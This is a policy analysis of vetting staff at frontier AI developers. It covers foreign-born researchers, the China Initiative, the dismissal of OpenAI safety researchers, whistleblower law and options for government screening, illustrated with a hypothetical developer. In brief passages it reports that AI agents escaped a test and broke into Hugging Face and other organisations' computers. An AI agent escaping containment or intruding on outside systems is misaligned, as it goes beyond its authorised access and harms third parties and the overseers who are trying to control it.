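About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, cited in Just Security.

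MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, sampled 675 authors whose papers NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2019. It classed them by the country of their first degree, a rough guide to where they grew up. MacroPolo (2020) found that 53% of these top researchers worked outside that country. Among those working in the United States, more than two-thirds had a foreign first degree, according to *global ai talent flows* (2021), a blog post that reproduces the study's main findings. Chinese universities had educated 29% of the whole sample. By 2022 they had educated 38% of the top researchers at American institutions, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

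These figures cover people who publish conference papers, many of them at universities, and company-level figures are not public. Nor can someone's current citizenship be inferred from a first degree earned in Beijing. But if Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections, has 300 researchers and matches the 38% figure, 114 of them studied in China, and most of those probably have family there. A company that copied the government's rule of refusing access whenever doubt remains would turn some of them away because their parents live in China.

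The best evidence on how such researchers react to suspicion comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to fight economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China, not stolen secrets. Some failed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted as the China Initiative was ending. Of these scientists, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and those who had thought about leaving may not have left. The paper also uses the addresses on published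 papers to track moves, and reports that departures rose after 2018. The pandemic and better jobs in China may explain part of that rise.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on the 100 Chinese AI researchers in the 2019 sample who were then working at American institutions. KrASIA reports that by 2025, 87 were still in the United States and ten had returned to China. That period includes the last two years of the China Initiative, so official suspicion did not cause a mass departure from this group. But the figure leaves out students who never came. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that only 42% of top researchers worked abroad in 2022, down 13 percentage points in three years, and some of those who stayed home might once have applied to American companies.

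One reply is that a company can vet only the staff in sensitive roles. If 50 of Larkfield's 3,000 employees can reach the model weights, a deep check covers only those 50, perhaps 19 of whom studied in China. Vetting by role works less well for protecting a training method that all 300 researchers use. It could also limit the careers of people with family in China, if they rarely get the most interesting jobs.

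Just Security adds that good vetting would let companies keep foreign staff whom the government might otherwise bar entirely. That is plausible, since officials had considered such a ban. But the June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign employees followed a flaw in a model, and vetting would not have prevented it.

### Speed

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries. AsiaOne quotes him alongside the five people who described years of ignored warnings at the company. In his November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California's Attorney General also accused OpenAI of putting rapid development ahead of safety, but the lawsuit concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations'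 computers, not staff. Neither DePue nor the Attorney General measured how much time better security would take.

RAND's account of the highest security levels gives some idea of the trade-offs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that protecting research ideas from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, separate supply chains, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare. They call these "major organizational trade-offs" and leave each company to decide which ideas justify them.

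Vetting probably slows work less than most measures on that list. A background check delays a new employee once, by days or weeks if a private firm does it, or by about eight months if the company needs something like a Top Secret clearance. With provisional access, the employee can do less sensitive work for some of that time. Dividing up knowledge slows people every day, because a researcher who isn't allowed to read a colleague's code has to ask permission or solve the same problem again. A company worried about speed therefore has more reason to resist dividing up knowledge than to resist background checks.

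Some delay may be worth accepting because a theft could erase more of a developer's lead. Suppose Larkfield is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and strict security would slow its research by 10% for two years. It would lose about 2.4 months of its lead. If a theft would erase all six months, the security would have to make theft at least 40 percentage points less likely to justify the delay. If the slowdown is 2%, eight points are enough. These numbers are invented, and a thief who lacks chips and engineers would not catch up fully. But the example favours starting with measures that slow down few people, such as deep checks on weight custodians.

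The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else and the ground Larkfield would lose to American rivals. Nevo expects companies to spend too little on security for these two reasons. DePue's remark fits that argument, and it supports rules that bind every developer more than it supports giving up on security.

### Dissent

An employee worried about safety can look a lot like an insider threat. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, complains to managers and talks to outside experts would match several warning signs without having done anything wrong. Many of their colleagues would too, since 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition on slowing development of the most advanced AI.

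The US government has used security vetting against a dissenting scientist. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The charges cited his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A review board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed in 1954. The Energy Secretary vacated that decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

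The same worry arose in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of two outside groups that OpenAI let examine the incident.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*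 (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a security reason to protect it.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders or leaking a story about OpenAI's newest models to the press. Korbak said the company told him verbally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. Balesni said it accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he called the stated reasons a pretext. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

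Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published what each person did, perhaps for good legal reasons, and the three have an obvious interest in their version. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR, which contradicts what Korbak says the company told him. Both sides could be partly right. The letter describes internal policies that "were being developed in real time", so the company may have enforced rules that the three thought they were following.

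There is no public evidence that OpenAI used a background check or a reliability score against them. But a company with strict vetting would hold many more records of its staff's contacts, travel and opinions, and could use those records with as little explanation.

Fear among staff also weakens security. Monitoring software misses a lot, so companies depend on employees to report odd behaviour and weak controls. Employees may stop reporting these problems if they think doing so will put them under suspicion.

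### What whistleblower law protects

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, added protection for certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Protection also depends on whom the employee tells.

| Who hears the report | A violation of the law | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
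|---|---|---|
| The Attorney General or a federal authority | Protects any employee | Protects safety staff whom SB 53 covers |
| A manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Protects any employee | Protects safety staff whom SB 53 covers |
| An outside evaluator or a journalist | No protection | No protection |

The bottom row matters most for the OpenAI case. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A company could hardly keep any secrets if staff could lawfully give them to any group that called itself a safety organisation. But without such a law, an employee like Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR, depends on his employer's rules.

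SB 53 has other gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law excludes contractors, does not make clear which employees count as safety staff, and sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000.

Its rule on evidence is stronger. Suppose a Larkfield tester warns the Attorney General about a model, and two weeks later the vetting team withdraws her access, citing a foreign contact she disclosed last year. Under the Labor Code section reprinted by FindLaw, she would have to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. Larkfield would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have withdrawn her access anyway. If she asks a judge for a temporary order in the meantime, the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues.

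Congress has been considering wider protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 he and Senator Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with contractors included. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the original bill the strongest proposal so far. Neither version had become law when they wrote in August.

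### Safeguards for the vetting process

A company could act before Congress does. It could start with written criteria based on conduct, such as copying restricted files or hiding a second job, and state that opinions about AI, petitions and protected reports do not count against anyone. The criteria should also list the outside evaluators that staff may talk to, what they may share and who can approve exceptions. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for rules of this kind, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations. Clear rules would also help the company, because an employee who broke them could not plausibly claim to have been confused.

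The people who make vetting decisions should not work for a manager whom the employee has criticised. A small panel with at least one member from outside the company would be better, and vetting files should stay closed to ordinary managers, as the SF-86 does at defence contractors. If someone loses access, the company should give written reasons and allow an appeal to people who had no part in the decision. It can protect its secrets without prejudging the appeal by suspending access at once and paying the person until the appeal ends.

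Oppenheimer lost his security clearance even though he had written charges, lawyers and a hearing. The commission that accused him also appointed the board that heard his case, and gave it FBI files that his lawyers could not see. An appeal inside an AI company could fail in the same way if the security team chose the panel and controlled the evidence. An outside auditor could check for this by comparing how often people lose access after raising a safety concern with how often others in similar jobs lose it.

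## Could the government vet AI staff, or authorise companies to check more?

The government could vet AI staff itself or authorise companies to check more, but only some ways of doing so would give companies the information they lack. A private company can ask questions and search public records, but it cannot look up an applicant's foreign contacts in intelligence files. This supports Thiergart and colleagues' doubt that private vetting is strong enough for SL5.

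Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections, wants to appoint a US permanent resident as one of its weight custodians. She is friendly with a businessman she met abroad. Neither she nor Larkfield knows that he works for a foreign intelligence service, but US intelligence agencies do. Her case would go differently under each of four approaches: voluntary government help, classified contracts, an override of California's background-check law and a new screening statute.

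### Voluntary help under NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with "personnel vetting", as well as sharing threat intelligence, running joint test attacks and protecting data centres. Agencies can therefore comply without helping to vet anyone, and companies can decline to take part.

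Before the memorandum, the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) had proposed that the government help the builders and users of advanced AI data centres with personnel screening. But it also proposed making federal assistance conditional on meeting security requirements, and section 4(c) contains no such condition.

The 120 days ended on 3 October. As of early December, there was no public report of an agency vetting an AI company's staff under the memorandum. Such work could be going on unannounced. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that much of what the government does with AI companies is confidential. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is also one of the officials responsible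 for the partnerships. But the five commitments that six companies made to the task force in December do not include staff vetting, according to Stan's list.

The simplest help the government could give is advice on what to ask applicants. Just Security proposes a stronger role, in which the government keeps any sensitive intelligence to itself and gives the company only a recommendation about access. Larkfield would submit the applicant's name, and an agency would find the link to the businessman and recommend keeping her away from the weights, without saying why. Larkfield would still make the final decision, though few security chiefs would overrule an intelligence agency.

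The memorandum gives agencies no new legal powers, because they must carry it out within existing law and budgets. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from disclosing records about citizens and permanent residents without their written consent. The act has exceptions, but an agency would face less legal risk if the applicant had agreed to the check. California's ICRAA is probably less of an obstacle, because it regulates those who collect information for a fee, and an agency could give its advice for free.

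Title VII is a bigger risk for Larkfield, because the law's national-security exception may not cover optional help under a presidential memorandum. If the agency based its advice on the applicant's birthplace, Larkfield could break the law by following that advice, even if it didn't know the agency's reasons.

She would have little recourse against the government, because the White House memorandum expressly creates no rights enforceable in court. She could still sue Larkfield, but would struggle to prove why it rejected her.

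### Classified contracts

The government could also give AI developers more classified work, which would bring the staff who do it into the clearance system. This requires no new law and allows the deepest check, because investigators can use both the SF-86 and intelligence files. The memorandum may lead to more of this work. It requires agencies to speed up their adoption of advanced models from several suppliers and to start building a reserve of outside AI experts, some of whom would presumably need clearances.

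The drawback is that who gets vetted under a contract depends on what work the government needs done, not on who could do the most damage. Suppose an intelligence agency hires Larkfield to adapt its model for classified analysis, and 12 engineers need clearances for the work. If three of them are among the 50 people who can reach Larkfield's commercial weights, the government won't vet the other 47 under the contract. Larkfield is not allowed to add them to the list just to have them checked. The applicant with the dangerous friend would almost certainly be ineligible for a clearance because she is not a citizen.

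The government could clear more people if it shared more secrets with them. Nevo proposes faster clearances for key industry staff so that agencies can give them classified intelligence about threats. Larkfield's head of security clearly needs such briefings, and some custodians might too, but briefing every engineer who handles weights would be hard to justify.

The government could also pay Larkfield to train a separate model for it. The government can classify information that a company produces for it, so everyone who handled that model's weights could need a clearance. But if the model were an adapted version of Larkfield's commercial one, a thief could steal the commercial weights instead and get most of the same abilities.

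The government decides who gets a security clearance, and people who lose their appeal to its review panel can rarely get a court to reconsider the decision itself. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a clearance decision, and courts have generally ruled that they cannot either.

### A federal override of California's law

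Two proposals would have Congress override ICRAA so that companies could keep outside firms' background reports from applicants, but they differ greatly in scope.

Lyons wants companies, especially in technology, to have federal authority to check employees for "foreign ownership, control, or influence". He does not limit this to particular jobs. The phrase comes from rules on investors in defence contractors, and it is unclear how it would apply to a person. It would surely cover an employee who secretly receives a salary from a foreign university, but it might not cover one who has a brother in Shanghai.

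Just Security suggests overriding only the procedural parts of ICRAA and similar state laws, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. Under this version, Larkfield could commission a confidential report on a weight custodian but not on a recruiter. Neither proposal includes draft legislation, so some important details are open, such as whether ICRAA's seven-year limit on adverse information counts as procedural.

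Under either proposal, Congress would also have to change the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. Even then, the override would let a company keep its report secret but would not give it any new information. The firm that Larkfield hired could investigate the applicant without telling her and still have no way of knowing that her friend was a spy.

The gain would be modest, and she would lose the chance to correct mistakes in the report. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the company to give her a summary that leaves out the sources, or by letting an independent reviewer see the full report.

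Another of Lyons's proposals might help employers more, and it does not depend on secret reports. The government would publicly designate organisations that it considers part of a foreign espionage effort, including named talent programmes, and make it a crime to knowingly accept money from them. Larkfield could then ask every applicant whether they had taken money from anyone on the list. An applicant could lie, but the company would have clear grounds to dismiss them if it later found out. The ban would apply to anyone who knowingly took the money, whether American or Chinese.

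Lyons also wants researchers who report pressure from China's government to receive protection instead of prosecution, which might persuade some to come forward before they hand anything over. He also proposes tax credits for companies' counter-espionage programmes. The credits would most help start-ups that cannot afford their own investigators.

### A statute that orders checks and opens records

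Congress could instead require AI developers to screen certain staff and give the developers access to government records for this purpose, much as it has for banks and securities firms. Lyons proposes mandatory counterintelligence assessments for every federal contractor and grant recipient. That would cover a university laboratory with a federal grant to study wheat, but not an AI developer that took no federal money. A law based on access to powerful models would be much better targeted.

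The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, the precedent Nevo cites, are a closer model than banking law because they are meant to prevent sabotage. Companies that run nuclear power plants must fingerprint people before letting them into protected areas without an escort, and they receive each person's criminal record from the FBI. They also check credit and work history, arrange a psychological assessment and watch for worrying behaviour afterwards. The company decides whom to admit, and anyone it refuses can have the decision reviewed.

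An AI statute could use SB 53's thresholds of computing power and revenue to define which companies it covers. At those companies, it could cover everyone, including contractors, who can copy unreleased weights or change who has access to them.

Deciding which records to open would be harder. FBI criminal records are the obvious start, and they would reveal a fraud conviction that an applicant had hidden. But Larkfield's applicant has no convictions, so checks modelled on those in banking would not identify her. To identify her, Congress would have to let an intelligence agency compare applicants' names and contacts with its own files.

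Congress would then have to decide what the agency could tell the company. If the agency explained its concern, the businessman's employers might discover that American intelligence had identified him. If it gave only a yes or no, the applicant could not explain that she hardly knew him. A reasonable compromise would give her an unclassified summary and an appeal to someone with a clearance who worked for neither the agency nor Larkfield. Federal courts already let prosecutors replace some classified evidence with summaries in criminal trials. The statute could also forbid refusals based on political opinions or protected safety complaints.

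Such a law would apply to every large developer, so none would lose applicants to a rival with easier checks. Developers would also find it much easier to rely on Title VII's national-security exception.

The current administration seems unlikely to ask for such a law. At the launch of the White House Accord in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). An industry body is more likely. Clayton may allow the leading companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). It could write common screening rules, as FINRA does for brokers. But without a law like the one behind FINRA, it could neither get FBI records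 for its members nor bind a developer that refused to join.

| | Voluntary help | Classified contracts | Override of ICRAA | Screening statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies gain | Government advice, possibly based on intelligence | A full clearance investigation | Confidential reports from outside firms | FBI records, and intelligence checks if Congress allows them |
| New law needed | None for advice; perhaps some for deeper checks | None | A federal act, plus changes to federal credit-reporting law | A federal act |
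| Who is covered | Staff whom a willing company and an agency agree to check | Staff who need classified access, almost all of them citizens | Technology staff generally (Lyons) or defined sensitive roles (Just Security) | Everyone with specified access at large developers |
| Who decides | The company, on the agency's advice | The government | The company | The company, the government or both |
| Recourse for someone rejected | Ordinary employment claims | Written reasons and a review panel, with exceptions | Ordinary employment claims, with less chance to see the evidence | Whatever Congress provides |
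| Would it find the applicant's link to the spy? | Possibly | No, because she is not a citizen | No | Only if it includes intelligence files |

### Government influence over research

A government that helps decide who may work on advanced AI could use that power to keep out its critics. The Oppenheimer case is an old example, and the Trump administration is already closely involved in other decisions about AI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could have access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration had still not published the framework behind its decisions on models in October. According to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), staff at the federal centre for AI standards, supposedly an independent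 part of the Commerce Department, had begun reporting informally to the White House. None of this concerned vetting, but it gives researchers some reason to doubt that officials would keep politics out of vetting decisions.

Supporters of a larger government role think the stakes are too high to leave vetting to companies. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the security of frontier developers is a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". Foreign governments are also secretly trying to influence these companies. The danger of political abuse is smaller if the checks cover a few dozen custodians at each company and the law sets out the grounds for refusal than if officials can give informal advice about anyone.

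Government files can also be stolen. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A central file on everyone with access to the weights of American AI models would be very useful to a spy looking for someone to blackmail.

### Secret evidence against workers

Clearance applicants also face secret evidence, but most of them can find work that doesn't need a clearance. An AI researcher may have fewer alternatives, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. If all those companies consulted the same agency, one mistaken match could count against her at each one. When companies investigate separately, another company may notice the mistake.

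Supporters can still argue, as Just Security does, that vetting is better than a complete bar on foreign staff. This is a good argument for vetting foreign researchers, but a much weaker one for vetting American citizens, whom such a bar would not affect. For citizens, the case for using secret evidence must depend on the value of catching a spy the company would otherwise miss.

### What happens when a company and the government fall out

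The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for assurances that the military would not use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Similar disputes could affect vetting. The White House memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

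If Larkfield's custodians had clearances through such a contract, the government would stop vetting them once they no longer did classified work. They would still have access to Larkfield's commercial weights, so a dispute over how the military uses AI could leave the company less protected against foreign spies. Larkfield might also hesitate to give a hostile administration a list of the people who control its most valuable files.

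Supporters can answer that section 4(c) covers only willing companies, and that the memorandum does not make contracts depend on accepting help with vetting. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) also describes the partnerships as voluntary. But the law firm asks whether joining the memorandum's reserve of AI experts could become an informal expectation of doing business with the Pentagon. Accepting help with vetting could become one too. A statute could prevent this by requiring the vetting agency to serve every covered developer on the same terms, even one suing the government.
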